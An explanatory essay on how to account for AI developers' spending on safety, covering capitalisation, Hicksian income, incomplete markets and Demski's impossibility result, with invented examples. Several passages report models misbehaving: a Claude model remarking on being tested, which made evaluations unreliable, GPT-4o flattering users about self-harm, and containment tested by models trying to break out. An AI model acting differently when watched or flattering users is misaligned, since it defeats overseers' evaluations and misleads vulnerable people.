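# Reporting investment in AI safety when its assets have no market price

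## What periodic reports record and what safety investment consists of

Safety investment is the money, computing power ("compute") and staff time that a developer of artificial intelligence (AI) spends now to make its systems less likely to cause harm later. It pays for research into how AI models behave, tests of what they can do, and the monitoring and security around them. Companies report on their other investments at regular intervals, and they can roughly value many of their assets, such as data centres, by looking up what similar ones sell for. Developers cannot value the results of safety investment this way, because they sell almost none of them. For example, a set of tests that would reveal whether a model can help someone build a weapon has no resale price. Developers publish partial figures on their safety work, and *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance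 Tool* (Lifland, 2026) proposes regular audited reports of how they use their compute.

### Balance sheets, income statements and accounting periods

An accounting period is the time that a set of accounts covers, usually a year or a quarter. The *Beginners' Guide to Financial Statement* (2007), from the US securities regulator, the SEC, describes four main financial statements: the balance sheet, the income statement, the cash flow statement and the statement of changes in shareholders' interests. The first two matter most for safety investment. A balance sheet shows what a company owns (its assets) and what it owes (its liabilities) at the end of the period. The difference is the shareholders' equity. An income statement subtracts the costs of making the period's sales from the value of those sales to arrive at a profit or a loss. In the broad sense, income is what a firm gained over the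 period after keeping its opening wealth intact, though theory limits what that can mean when some of the wealth has no price.

A cost is whatever the company gives up to obtain something. An expense is the part of a cost the company charges against the current period's income. Accountants can expense a cost, charging all of it at once, or capitalise it, recording it as an asset and charging it against income over later periods. Spreading an asset's cost over its useful life is called depreciation for machinery and amortisation for assets without physical form.

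In an invented example, a small developer starts the year with $1,000 in cash and no debts. Customers pay it $600, it pays $400 in salaries, and it buys a server for $300 that will last three years. It ends the year with $900 in cash, $100 less than it started with. The accountant counts only a third of the server's price, $100, as an expense this year, so expenses come to $500 and profit to $100. The balance sheet lists $900 in cash and the server at $200, for a total of $1,100, which is $100 more than the company had at the start.

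Suppose that $150 of those salaries went to engineers who built a set of safety tests with a useful life of three years. If the accountant expenses the $150, the figures above don't change and the tests appear nowhere on the balance sheet. If she capitalises it, she charges only $50 to this year, profit doubles to $200, and the balance sheet gains an asset of $100. Either way, the company has the same cash and the same tests, and the total charge over three years is the same.

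Whether the tests are an asset at all is a separate question. The International Accounting Standards Board's *Conceptual Framework for Financial Reporting* (2018), reproduced in a 2022 edition by the Hong Kong Institute of Certified Public Accountants (HKICPA), defines an asset as an economic resource that a company controls now because of something that has already happened, such as a purchase. Such a resource is any right that could bring the company economic benefits. The benefit need not be likely, and avoiding a future payment counts as one. Spending money is evidence that a company sought such a benefit, but it does not prove that the company obtained an asset. According to the HKICPA text, a company consumes some services, such as its employees' work, at the moment it receives them.

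### The main kinds of safety investment

Alignment research aims to make a model's behaviour, goals and values match what its developers intend. By the end of the year it has produced knowledge, such as a training method that works, code, and a record of what failed. Some of that knowledge goes into the current model and has no further use once the company retires that model, while the rest may carry over to the next one.

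Interpretability research tries to work out what happens inside a model, and its recent history shows how uncertain the lasting value of safety spending can be. According to Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let's Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques*, researchers in 2023 found a way to match combinations of artificial neurons to concepts, and tens of millions of dollars flowed into the field. By 2024 and 2025, the methods that had worked on small, simplified models were failing on real ones. Different teams mapped the same model and got different results, and when researchers used the maps for practical jobs such as lie detection, simpler techniques generally did as well. Researchers did learn which approaches to drop, but an accountant who had recorded the maps as an asset in 2023 would have had to write off most of their value.

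An organisation's evaluation capacity consists of the people, test suites, tools and compute that let it test AI models for dangerous abilities or behaviour. A benchmark, which is a standard set of tasks with a scoring method, can be reused for several models in a row, but an uplift study, which compares how well people do a harmful task with and without a model's help, produces a finding about one model at one time. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Singapore AI Safety Institute, 2026) describes a steady turnover even among benchmarks: researchers introduce them, developers improve on them or game them, and soon the best models all score too close to the top for the test to distinguish them.

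Monitoring means watching models at work. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes monitors that check a model's written reasoning and actions for mistakes or unsafe behaviour. The monitoring software lasts, but the compute that runs it is used up, and past monitoring gives no protection now beyond what staff learned from the alerts. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) reflects this in a hypothetical disclosure that lists classifiers, the programs that screen a model's inputs and outputs, on a separate line from research.

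Security spending pays for measures that keep outsiders from stealing or tampering with models and keep the models inside their intended systems. OpenAI lists sandboxes that limit what a model may do, virtual machines that isolate it from the underlying computer, and network barriers that cut the whole cluster off from the internet. All of these remain in place at the end of the year. How much protection they give depends on the models they contain, so OpenAI tests them by having its strongest models try to break out.

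Each of these activities also trains the people who do it. Economists already treat training as an investment. Jonathan Haskel, for example, counts employer-provided training alongside design and branding in UNSW BusinessThink's *Driving competitive advantage through intangible investments*. But employees take their experience with them if they resign.

Some safety effort involves no purchase. La Nación's *Dario Amodei, de Anthropic, vuelve a proponer frenar el ritmo* reports that Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, moved staff from making models more capable to alignment and security, and delayed training its next leading model. Salaries stayed the same after the move. The delay may have cost more than either team, but accounts do not record sales that a company chose to postpone.

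### Why these things have no market price

A developer pays market prices for researchers' work, chips rented by the hour, and testing by outside firms. The test suite, methods and practised team it builds with them have no market price.

One reason is that nobody trades them. Haskel's slides for the Institute for Fiscal Studies' *Raising UK Productivity* (2025) note that a phone company that goes bust can sell its headquarters, but its software, like other intangible capital (assets without physical form), is much harder to sell. Econlib similarly notes that a failed effort to develop a product has little or no salvage value for investors to recover. Safety tests are also hard to sell because a buyer will want to see them before paying, and a developer that has seen the questions can prepare its model for them. The Singapore AI Safety Institute says outside audits should ideally be arranged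 so that developers cannot know exactly which tests the evaluator runs.

The results are also hard to separate from the firm, because intangibles often gain their value in combination. Imperial College London's *Intangible assets are key to modern economic activity* gives the example of the Harry Potter films, in which a script, graphics software and theatrical design were very lucrative together. Similarly, a monitoring system built around one company's models and data formats might be of little use to another company that lacks the engineers who know which alerts to ignore.

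Safety research also benefits others, since rival developers can use a published method for free. The Singapore AI Safety Institute wants more such sharing, on the model of Boeing and Airbus, which compete for orders but cooperate on aviation safety. According to the HKICPA text, know-how in the public domain is typically not an asset of any company that holds it. Safety research may therefore do the most good when it is published, which leaves its owner with nothing to sell.

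The hardest obstacle to pricing safety work is that much of it matters most in events that may never happen. Fire insurance can still be priced because insurers have records of many similar fires, but nobody has a comparable record of AI systems escaping control or helping to cause an epidemic. When safety work succeeds, nobody can count the harm it prevented. Most of that harm would have fallen on people outside the company, so even a perfectly informed owner would pay to prevent only the share it expected to bear.

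### Spending, capacity, value and safety achieved

A report on safety investment might state the amount spent, the capacity built, the value of that capacity, or the safety achieved. The amount spent is the easiest to report, since it comes from payroll and invoices, although someone must first decide which work counts as safety. *How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?* (Westover and Sheffield, 2026) calls that boundary fuzzy. Capacity is what the company can now do, and an outsider could check it by counting tasks, staff and available compute. The value of that capacity is its worth to somebody, in money or in harm avoided, and estimating it requires a forecast. Safety achieved is how much less likely the company's systems are to cause harm than they would otherwise have been.

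These can move independently. The table follows one invented suite of tests for dangerous hacking ability over four years.

| Year | Spent | Capacity at year end | Value of the suite | Safety of the company's systems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $10 million | 400 tasks, 12 staff | High: scores separate dangerous models from harmless ones | Unchanged: no release decision has drawn on it |
| 2 | $2 million | 400 tasks, 12 staff | Higher: a new law demands such tests before release | Better: the tests expose a flaw and engineers repair it |
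| 3 | $6 million | 700 tasks, 15 staff | Low: the new model can tell when it is under test | Unknown |
| 4 | $3 million | 700 tasks, 5 staff | Partly restored: engineers have removed the giveaway cues | Worse: the tests reveal a danger and managers release the model anyway |

The third year has real counterparts. The Singapore AI Safety Institute cites outside testers at Apollo Research, who found that a Claude model often remarked on being in a test and concluded that their results were not reliable evidence of its alignment. 80,000 Hours' *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own* explains that if a model detects that it is being tested, it may behave well because it is safe or only because of the test. A developer in this position could double its spending and its number of tasks and learn no more than before.

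The outcome in the fourth year depends on what managers do with a result. The Singapore AI Safety Institute observes that a company that finds something worrying may escalate it and fix it, or may play it down to get on with other priorities. The suite itself would be the same in either case. According to 80,000 Hours, testers told OpenAI that they could not tell whether its Astra model was safe, and the company released it.

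Even with a good test suite and attentive managers, the worst behaviour that testers find is only a lower bound on the worst that a model could do. The Singapore AI Safety Institute judges that current tests cannot show that a model lacks a given harmful ability. In April 2025 OpenAI's evaluations missed how readily its GPT-4o model flattered users and agreed with them, in some cases about harming themselves. If a company's models become much more dangerous while its safeguards get only somewhat better, the public is at greater risk than a year earlier, even though spending, capacity and value have all gone up.

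Published ratings can blur these differences. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), which grades developers, placed OpenAI first for risk assessment because of its broader evaluation suite and its work with outside testers. These are sensible things to reward, but the ranking is a judgement about capacity.

### Who reads such reports

The IASB writes its framework for ordinary company accounts to serve investors, lenders and other creditors, who must decide whether to buy or sell shares, make a loan, or vote for or against the management. They want to know how much cash the company will bring in and how well its managers have used what they had. The accounts are meant to help these readers estimate what the whole company is worth, not to state it. An investor in an AI developer would therefore ask whether safety work protects future sales, for instance by preventing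 a lawsuit or a blocked release, and might reasonably judge the same spending prudent in one company and wasteful in another.

Regulators and the public may also find the accounts useful, but the HKICPA text says that the reports are not primarily for them. A regulator deciding whether to allow a release, send inspectors or demand further safeguards needs to know whether the company could detect a dangerous ability and what it would do next, and it cannot learn either from a spending total. Members of the public decide which products to use and which laws to support, but they cannot demand a company's records. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* gives better visibility for the public, outside evaluators and governments as its reason for publishing figures.

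Staff and job candidates read the reports to choose an employer. Zvi Mowshowitz's *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as saying that many recruits joined because the company was known for some responsible practice. Amodei asks them to give that reason to the companies they turned down, and says those companies then usually take more interest in the practice. Staff can also see things that outside readers cannot. David Robinson led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports and then resigned. His statement, which Mowshowitz reproduces in *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken*, was mainly a complaint about culture, which a count of tests or safety staff would not have revealed.

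## Income with and without a market price for every asset

### Hicks's definition and his doubts

Economists usually credit John Hicks with the broad definition of income as the gain after keeping opening wealth intact. In *Value and Capital* (1939), he wrote that people calculate their income to learn how much they can consume without impoverishing themselves. He therefore defined a man's income for a week as the most he can consume and "still expect to be as well off at the end" as at the beginning. *Hicksian Income in the Conceptual Framework* (Bromwich, Macve and Sunder, 2010) applies this idea to a company, whose income is the most it could pay its shareholders in a period without reducing the value of the money it expects to receive later.

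*A Note on the Hicksian Concept of Income* (Zacharias, 2002) describes three definitions of income that Hicks considered, each based on a different meaning of being "as well off". Income No. 1 is the most a person can spend while keeping the money value of his wealth constant, so a saver with $100 and an interest rate of 10% has an income of $10. Income No. 2 is the most he can spend this year and still expect to spend the same amount every later year. If he expects interest of 10% this year and 20% from then on, he can spend $18.33, which leaves $91.67 to earn him $18.33 every year afterwards. Income No. 3 also allows for changing prices. If interest stays at 10% and prices rise by 4% a year, he needs $104 at the end of the year to buy what $100 bought at the start, so his income is $6.

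Hicks doubted that any of these could serve as a foundation for theory. Zacharias notes that Hicks wrote the chapter to justify leaving income out of his account of how economies change. All three versions depend on a person's expectations, which nobody else can observe. Only Income No. 1 has a counterpart that an outsider could work out afterwards, by adding what the person spent to the change in the market value of their property. Hicks called that figure "almost completely objective", but Bromwich and colleagues point out that he did so on the condition that the calculation leave out changes in people's own earning power. In a company, the equivalent is the skill with which managers and staff use what the company owns, and much of a safety team's value comes from such skill. Hicks added that backward-looking income figures have no bearing on decisions, because nobody can change what has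 already happened.

Hicks returned to the subject in 1979, using the example of an early nineteenth-century mill-owner who wants to know how much he can safely take out of his business. The mill-owner can rely on his own judgement, but an accountant who reports to tax officials and outside shareholders needs rules that leave less room for argument, including one for depreciation. Hicks considered such rules essentially arbitrary. He could define an objective income for a business only by supposing that someone bought the whole business at the start of the year and sold it at the end.

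### Income from an asset with known payments

Income No. 1 is easiest to calculate for an asset whose payments are certain. Suppose that an asset will pay $55 after one year and $60.50 after two, and that anyone can borrow or lend at 10%. Lending $50 today brings in $55 after one year, and lending another $50 brings in $60.50 after two, so the asset is worth $100 now. A year later its owner has received the $55, and the payment still to come is worth $60.50 ÷ 1.1 = $55. Income for the first year is the cash received plus the closing value minus the opening value:

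55 + 55 − 100 = 10

The owner can spend that $10, lend the other $45 she received, and still have $100 of wealth. In the second year her income from the asset is 60.50 + 0 − 55 = $5.50, and the $45 earns $4.50 in interest, so she can spend $10 again.

Christensen and Demski (2017), in *Classical Foundations*, show that income calculated this way always equals the interest rate times the opening value, here $10 (10% of $100) and then $5.50 (10% of $55). The fall in the asset's value, which they call economic depreciation, is $45 in the first year and $55 in the second. An accountant who spread the $100 evenly would charge $50 each year and report income of $5 and then $10.50. Both methods give total income of $15.50 and differ only in how they divide it between the two years.

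New information complicates even this simple case. Suppose the owner learns during the first year that the final payment will be $66. The closing value rises to $60, and the same calculation gives an income of $15. Much of that is a windfall, so it is a poor guide to what the asset normally earns. According to Bromwich and colleagues, Hicks came to prefer a method from the Swedish economist Erik Lindahl, which also revalues the opening wealth with hindsight. If the owner had known about the $66 from the start, she would have valued the asset at $104.55, so her income under this method is $10.45. Hicks accepted that this figure often depends mostly on what people expect to happen after the year ends.

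### Why owners agree when every claim has a price

In a perfect market, everyone can buy and sell at the same known price, and nobody's trades are large enough to move it. A market is complete when people can trade a claim on every possible future outcome. If a market is both perfect and complete, the asset above can only sell for $100. If somebody offered it for $96, a buyer could borrow $100, buy the asset, use its payments to repay the loan, and keep $4 without putting in any of their own money. Other buyers would do the same until the price rose to $100.

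The owners' plans for the money don't affect this value. An owner who needs to pay a hospital bill can sell the asset for $100 today. An owner who is saving for retirement can lend out the $55 when it arrives and will have $121 after two years, the same as if she had lent $100 from the start. Both would rather own an asset worth $101, whenever its payments arrive. Both would therefore tell a company's managers to choose the plan with the highest market value, and both would be right to welcome a higher income.

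The same reasoning extends to uncertain payments through state prices. A state price is the value today of $1 paid only if a particular outcome occurs. An asset's value is the sum of its possible payments, each multiplied by the state price for its outcome. Owners with very different fears about the future can trade claims on these outcomes. Suppose a claim to $1 after a flood costs 10 cents. An owner whose home might flood, and who values that dollar at 30 cents today, buys claims until she has enough protection that another is worth only 10 cents to her. An owner with a lower valuation sells claims until his rises to 10 cents. After trading, they place the same value on a little more money in each outcome, so they agree on what any small addition to the company's assets is worth.

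Christensen and Demski write that accountants took their vocabulary of value and income from an idealised world in which every asset has a market price. But Bromwich and colleagues observe that nobody in that world needs an income statement. Anyone can look up the price of everything a company owns and calculate the change in its wealth.

### What Beaver and Demski argued

The accounting theorists William Beaver and Joel Demski examined what happens to income when some assets have no market price in *The Nature of Income Measurement* (1979). They began by defining measurement strictly, as giving things numbers whose order matches an order that already exists among the things. Christensen (2013), in *The Determinants of Accounting Information*, explains this with people's heights. The taller of two people must get the larger number. Weight would be a poor measure of height because taller people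 are often, but not always, heavier. Nobody can measure a person's "size" until someone has decided what makes one person bigger than another.

Beaver and Demski next assume that ranking a company's plans by income should give the same order as its owners' preferences. If the owners prefer building a test suite to building a new product, the test suite must show the higher income. Since a company reports one income figure to all its owners, this is possible only if they rank the plans in the same way.

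When markets are complete and perfect, all owners rank a firm's plans in the same order, because everyone is better off with the plan that has the higher market value. When some claims don't trade, two owners may rank the same plans in opposite orders. No single number can then match both rankings, however good the data or careful the accountant. *A Theory of Competitive Equilibrium in Stock Market Economies* (Hart and Grossman, 1979) reached a parallel conclusion in economics. When markets are incomplete, a firm's profits at different dates and in different circumstances cannot be combined into a single index, so telling a manager to maximise profit is not a definite instruction.

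Beaver and Demski proved only that a shared measure of income may not exist when markets are incomplete, so one may still exist in many particular cases. Even when none exists, each owner can calculate a consistent income for herself. The argument also doesn't affect figures that don't measure value, such as the amount spent on safety or the number of tests in a suite. And a figure that fails as a measurement may still be informative. Beaver and Demski thought of income as a message about the company, a view that Demski later developed with John Christensen in *The Accounting System as an Information Channel* (2017).

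Anyone who rejects the premise that income has to match the owners' preferences must say what it matches instead. Christensen doubts that company accounts meet the formal definition of measurement at all, because it is unclear which relationship among companies or assets the numbers are meant to preserve.

### A safety asset and a product asset

In a small invented example, next year will bring either a serious AI incident or none. The only thing people can trade is a riskless bond, which costs $1 now and pays $1 next year whatever happens. A company has $40 to spend and can buy one of two assets. The safety asset will pay $100 if there is an incident, because it limits the company's losses, and nothing otherwise. The product asset will pay $60 if there is no incident and nothing if there is one, because an incident would force the product off the market.

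The company has two owners, Ruth and Omar. Ruth values a dollar at 50 cents in either outcome, so her personal state prices are 0.5 and 0.5. Omar's are 0.2 for an incident and 0.8 for no incident. Each owner's state prices must add up to 1 because a bond that pays $1 in both outcomes costs $1. In the table, income is the value of the asset minus the $40 the company paid for it.

| Who is valuing | State price: incident | State price: no incident | Safety asset: value | Safety asset: income | Product asset: value | Product asset: income |
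|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ruth | 0.5 | 0.5 | $50 | +$10 | $30 | −$10 |
| Omar | 0.2 | 0.8 | $20 | −$20 | $48 | +$8 |
| Both, once incident claims trade at $0.30 | 0.3 | 0.7 | $30 | −$10 | $42 | +$2 |

Before incident claims are traded, Ruth and Omar disagree about which asset is better and whether buying either one made the company richer or poorer. If an accountant reports a $10 gain on the safety asset, that figure is correct by Ruth's valuation but not by Omar's.

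Omar and Ruth can disagree without either being mistaken, because a state price reflects both how likely an outcome is and how much a person would need the money if it happened. Suppose they both put the chance of an incident at 20%. Omar's other savings are safe, so a dollar is worth the same to him in either outcome, and his state prices are 0.2 and 0.8. Ruth has most of her savings in other AI companies, so an extra dollar would be worth four times as much to her after an incident as it would otherwise. Weighting the odds by that need gives 0.2 × 4 = 0.8 for an incident and 0.8 × 1 = 0.8 for none, so her state prices for the two outcomes are equal. Better forecasts would not settle their disagreement, because they already agree on the odds.

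The bond price requires only that the two state prices add up to 1, so the incident price could lie anywhere between 0 and 1 and the safety asset could be worth anything from $0 to $100. A model that estimates a fair value for the asset has to get its incident price from outside the market. Ruth and Omar do agree on the total value of some combinations of assets, and disagree only about how to divide it between the parts. For example, three safety assets and five product assets together pay $300 whether or not there is an incident, just like 300 bonds. Ruth values this bundle at 3 × 50 + 5 × 30 = $300, and Omar values it at 3 × 20 + 5 × 48 = $300.

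Now suppose people start to trade an incident claim, which costs 30 cents and pays $1 after an incident. Ruth buys claims and Omar sells them until each values another one at 30 cents. A bundle of 100 claims has the same payoff as the safety asset, so both owners value the safety asset at $30. Buying 60 bonds and selling 60 incident claims has the same payoff as the product asset and costs $60 − $18 = $42. Ruth now agrees with Omar that paying $40 for the safety asset would be a loss.

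An imperfect market may narrow the range of owners' valuations without bringing them to a single value. Suppose dealers sell incident claims at 40 cents but pay only 25 cents for them. Owners who can trade as much as they like at those prices will end up valuing the safety asset between $25 and $40, and the product asset between $36 and $45. They would all agree that the company gained nothing by paying $40 for the safety asset, but might still disagree about whether it gained from the product asset.

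### When traded assets can replace the missing market

A company's owners can agree on the value of a safety asset that nobody trades if they can reproduce its payments with assets that do trade. Economists call this condition spanning. *Shareholder Unanimity* (Zierhut and Hara, 2025) surveys fifty years of research on when a company's owners agree about its plans, and traces the condition to work by Steinar Ekern and Robert Wilson in 1974. If traded assets can reproduce the payments from every plan open to the company, every plan has a market value. Once the owners have finished trading, none would then want to replace the most profitable plan with another that uses the same inputs.

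Other traded assets can span the safety asset even when nobody trades incident claims. Suppose shares in a rival developer cost $120 and will be worth $50 after an incident and $150 otherwise. An owner can buy 150 bonds and sell one rival share short, which means selling a borrowed share and buying it back next year. After an incident she has 150 − 50 = $100, and otherwise 150 − 150 = $0. The combination pays the same as the safety asset and costs 150 − 120 = $30, so the rival's share price determines the value of the safety asset.

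This works because the example has only two outcomes. Each additional outcome requires another independent traded asset. Suppose there are two kinds of incident, a theft of the company's model and a failure of the model itself, and the safety asset helps only with a failure. If the rival's shares fall equally after either kind, their price implies that $1 paid after any incident costs 30 cents, but not how much of the 30 cents is for theft and how much is for failure. The safety asset could then be worth anything from $0 to $30. At a price of $40, every owner would still call it a loss. At a price of $20, they could disagree again about whether it was a gain.

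Some safety investment meets the spanning condition. If a developer builds a monitoring tool that saves it a fixed $2 million a year in payments to an outside supplier, bonds can reproduce those savings, and the owners should agree on their value. The condition fails for the part of an asset's value that depends on an unprecedented event, if no share or insurance policy pays a different amount when that event happens than when it doesn't.

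Even with full spanning, when every claim has a price, shareholders may disagree about a large company's plans because those plans can change market prices. Zierhut and Hara therefore reject the view, held by many economists in the 1970s, that shareholders in complete markets would all want the highest market value. In the example, Ruth wants to buy incident claims and Omar wants to sell them. If the company is so large that building the safety asset would make these claims cheaper, Ruth gains as a buyer and Omar loses as a seller, so they may disagree about the plan before trading begins.

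### Agreement without a full set of prices

Owners can also agree because the company has few choices. In a model by the economist Peter Diamond, a company can change how much it produces but not the ratio between its yields in different outcomes. Its share price then shows what more of the same output would be worth. *Shareholders' unanimity with incomplete markets* (Carceles-Poveda and Coen-Pirani, 2009) similarly finds that shareholders agree on how much to invest if output grows in proportion to inputs and no shareholder has reached a borrowing limit. Shareholders who have reached the limit disagree with the others. These results are about the scale of investment. A developer that moves money from products to safety changes the ratio between what it will receive if an incident occurs and what it will receive otherwise, so Diamond's condition does not cover that choice.

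Owners may also agree if they think alike. Zierhut and Hara show that some forms of agreement still hold if all investors assign the same probabilities and care only about the average and the variance (the spread) of what they will receive. The investors must also be able to borrow and lend without risk, and to trade assets that reproduce the rest of their income. Each investor then holds a share of the same overall risk plus some riskless savings, and their personal state prices are the same even though many claims don't trade. Ruth doesn't meet these conditions unless she can trade away the risk to her other savings.

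When owners disagree about which asset to choose, one may be able to pay the other to accept a choice. Suppose that Ruth and Omar each own half the company and must choose one of the two assets, with no incident claims to trade. Ruth values the safety asset at $50 and the product asset at $30, so her half of the company is worth $10 more to her with the safety asset. Omar values them at $20 and $48, so his half is worth $14 less to him with the safety asset. Omar could pay Ruth $12 to accept the product asset, and both would prefer that to the safety asset. In 1974, the economist Jacques Drèze turned this reasoning into a rule that weights each owner's valuation by their share of the company and selects the plan with the highest total. With equal shares, the total is $35 for the safety asset and $39 for the product asset.

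Managers can use the weighted total to choose between assets, but it is a poor measure of what the company has gained. If Omar sells Ruth a tenth of the company and neither changes their valuations, Ruth's weight becomes 60%. The safety asset then scores $38 and the product asset $37.20, so their ranking reverses even though neither asset has changed. A report based on this method would have to revalue the company's test suite whenever shares changed hands. The total also depends on which shareholders are counted. Drèze used those who hold the shares after trading, while Hart and Grossman used the original ones. Zierhut and Hara cite an example in which all the original owners would be better off if the company departed from Hart and Grossman's rule and the winners compensated the losers.

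### Personal prices, share prices and conventions

Arya, Fellingham and colleagues (1996) show in *Income and Efficiency in Incomplete Markets* that income can still be meaningful when a resource has no market price. In their model, two firms use three resources to make two products. Each unit of Firm A's product takes four units of the third resource, and Firm A has only three. When the firms can trade, Firm A gets what it needs from Firm B, which has plenty, and makes 0.98 units of its product. If they cannot trade the third resource, Firm A can make only 0.75 units, and another unit of the resource would be worth about 22 cents to it. An extra unit would be worth nothing to Firm B, which still has more than it can use.

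Each firm's accounts use these values, called personal prices. Firm A receives $1.55 for its product, spends $0.88 on the resource it can still trade, and uses up $0.67 of its own stock, so its income is zero. Firm B's income is also zero. Zero is the correct income in this model because competition removes all profit. When every firm's income at these prices is zero, production is as efficient as the ban on trade allows.

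Income can still be meaningful when an asset has no market price, since an accountant could in principle find its personal price. Beaver and Demski's problem is a separate one that arises when owners value the same thing differently, which cannot happen in a model with no uncertainty about the future and no passage of time. The model also shows how hard personal prices are to find. Banning trade in the third resource lowered the price of the second from $3.54 to $2.34, although firms could still trade the second. An accountant would therefore have to understand the whole economy to value one untraded resource in one firm. Evaluation capacity presents a similar difficulty, since the same test suite may be worth a great deal to a developer that cannot release its next model without it and nothing to one that already has more tests than it can run.

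For a listed company, a simpler idea is to use its share price. Bromwich and colleagues think the nearest thing to an objective version of Hicks's income is the shareholders' return, meaning dividends plus the change in the share price. This covers the whole company, including the skills of its staff. But investors already know the share price, so they would learn nothing new from an income figure copied from it. The share price also doesn't divide the company's value among its assets. Christensen shows that if each asset is valued by how much less the company would be worth without it, and the assets depend on one another, the values can add up to more than the whole company. For example, if a test suite is useless without the team that runs it, and the team is useless without the suite, removing either one loses the full value of both.

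Bromwich and colleagues accept that income is fully objective only in complete and perfect markets. They disagree with the international and American standard setters, who in 2005 cited Hicks to support measuring income through changes in assets and liabilities. They want standard setters to treat accounting rules as conventions and judge them by their usefulness. A person facing an uninsured illness needs to know how it will affect her wealth, while someone about to retire wants to know how much he can spend each year, so no single concept of income suits them both. By their account, Ohlson took a similar view in *On the nature of income measurement* (1987), his commentary on Beaver and Demski, arguing that income reporting has inescapable conceptual limitations but is too deeply embedded in accounting tradition to abandon.

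These are good reasons to keep publishing income statements, but they do not refute Beaver and Demski's argument. A convention such as charging a third of a test suite's cost to each of three years can make companies' reports comparable and keep managers from choosing whichever figure suits them. It does not show that the suite lost a third of its value each year, or that it was worth its cost.

### Gains to owners and harm to everyone else

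Zierhut and Hara stress that shareholders' unanimous support for a plan does not prove that it is good for society. A manager seeking a plan that shareholders will accept can ignore people who hold no shares, while someone planning for society as a whole would have to consider them too.

Suppose the safety asset is a containment system that costs $40. After an incident it would save the company $100, as before, and would also spare people outside the company $900 in damage. Incident claims trade at 30 cents, and outsiders can buy and sell them too, so the system is worth $30 to the owners and $270 to the outsiders. The company's accounts would show a loss of $10 on a system worth $300 in total. The owners would all prefer the product asset, which shows a gain of $2.

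An insurance policy that paid the company $100 after an incident would look the same in the accounts. If it cost $40, it would also show a loss of $10, but it would not protect anyone outside the company.

Wider share ownership can lead shareholders to take some of the missing harm into account. A pension fund that holds shares in most large companies would bear part of the $900 and might want the containment system for that reason. Even so, Zierhut and Hara describe an economy in which everyone is a shareholder and the shareholders cannot improve on the company's plan by compensating one another. A planner limited to the same markets could still make everyone in that economy better off.

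The law can also change how much of the damage the owners count. If courts made the company pay for a third of the outsiders' damage, the containment system would save it another $300 after an incident. The system's value to the owners would rise from $30 to $120, turning a loss of $10 into a gain of $80, although the system would prevent no more harm than before.

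## Why no reporting standard is best for every reader

A company whose owners cannot agree on the value of a test suite can still report facts about it, such as how long it will stay useful, but somebody must choose which facts to report. Accounting theorists long tried to settle such choices with general criteria, including relevance, objectivity, fairness and verifiability. Demski (1973), in *The General Impossibility of Normative Accounting Standards*, argued that no set of such criteria can always identify the report a reader would prefer unless it takes account of that reader's beliefs and aims. Demski called these criteria "standards", but the result also affects the rules that companies must follow, because whoever writes a rule needs a reason to prefer it to the alternatives.

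### Reports as groups of possible states

The argument begins with a list of possible states of the world, each described completely enough to determine how every available choice would turn out. A reporting method sorts these states into groups, and the reader learns from the report which group contains the true state. Each state must belong to exactly one group, which makes the sorting a partition. The reader learns nothing if all the states are in one group, and learns exactly which state is the true one if each has its own group.

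Suppose a developer's safety tools will last either three years or one, and the current risk of a serious incident is either high or low. This gives four states. One standard requires a durability report, which reveals only whether the tools will last three years. Another requires a risk report, which reveals only whether the risk is high.

| State | Tools | Incident risk | Durability report | Risk report |
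|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Last | High | "Last" | "High" |
| 2 | Last | Low | "Last" | "Low" |
| 3 | Wear out | High | "Wear out" | "High" |
| 4 | Wear out | Low | "Wear out" | "Low" |

One report is as fine as another if each of its groups fits inside a single group of the other. A report that gave both facts would put each state in its own group, so it would be finer than either report in the table. Neither report in the table is as fine as the other. The durability report's "last" group contains one state with high risk and one with low risk, and the risk report's "high" group contains both tools that last and tools that wear out. Christensen and Demski (2017), in *Modeling Information*, stress that fineness ranks only some pairs of reports. Even three states can be grouped in five ways, and three of those groupings cannot be ranked against one another.

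The information in a report depends on how it groups the possible states, not on the labels used for the groups. Celsius and Fahrenheit thermometers give different numbers but the same information, and a risk report would give the same information if it used letters instead of words. The method also covers reports that may be wrong. In Christensen and Demski's weather forecast example, there are four states: wet or dry weather, each with a forecast of wet or dry. A "wet" forecast rules out the two states with a "dry" forecast, but the day could still be dry. In another of their examples, good news raises the chance of a favourable outcome from 50% to 73%, and bad news lowers it to 22%.

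### Readers who need different reports

Ines runs a foundation and must decide whether to fund a year-long, $2 million project to adapt the developer's published tools for university laboratories. The adapted tools will be worth $5 million to the foundation if they last and nothing if they have worn out, for a net gain of $3 million or a loss of $2 million. Tomas manages a group of hospitals and must decide whether to use the developer's system for the next three months. He expects to gain $400,000 if the incident risk is low and to lose $800,000 if it is high. The tools will work throughout those months whether the risk is low or high.

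Ines and Tomas both consider the four states equally likely. Without a report, Ines pays for the work and gains $500,000 on average, while Tomas turns the system down because he would lose $200,000 on average. The table shows each person's average gain with each report, before subtracting any charge for producing it.

| Reader | No report | Durability report | Risk report | Both facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
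| Ines | $500,000 | $1,500,000 | $500,000 | $1,500,000 |
| Tomas | $0 | $0 | $200,000 | $200,000 |

Ines should prefer the durability report, and Tomas should prefer the risk report. They agree on every probability, so better evidence about the tools or the risk would not lead them to choose the same report.

If neither of two reports is as fine as the other, there are two possible readers who would rank them in opposite order. Suppose report A is not as fine as report B. Then B separates at least two states that A groups together. A reader who has already ruled out every other state, and needs to act differently in those two, can choose the right action with report B but learns nothing from report A. The same argument with A and B exchanged gives a reader who needs A. A rule that ranked either report above the other for everyone would therefore be wrong for one of these readers.

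A reader who gets a finer report for free can ignore the extra detail, so she should do at least as well with it as with a coarser one. This is the simplest case of a theorem by the mathematician David Blackwell. Eichberger and Pasichnichenko (2025), in *Value of Partial Information*, point out that the theorem assumes readers who maximise their expected utility and know how the reports are produced. But many readers of a safety report don't know how often the tests behind it miss a danger.

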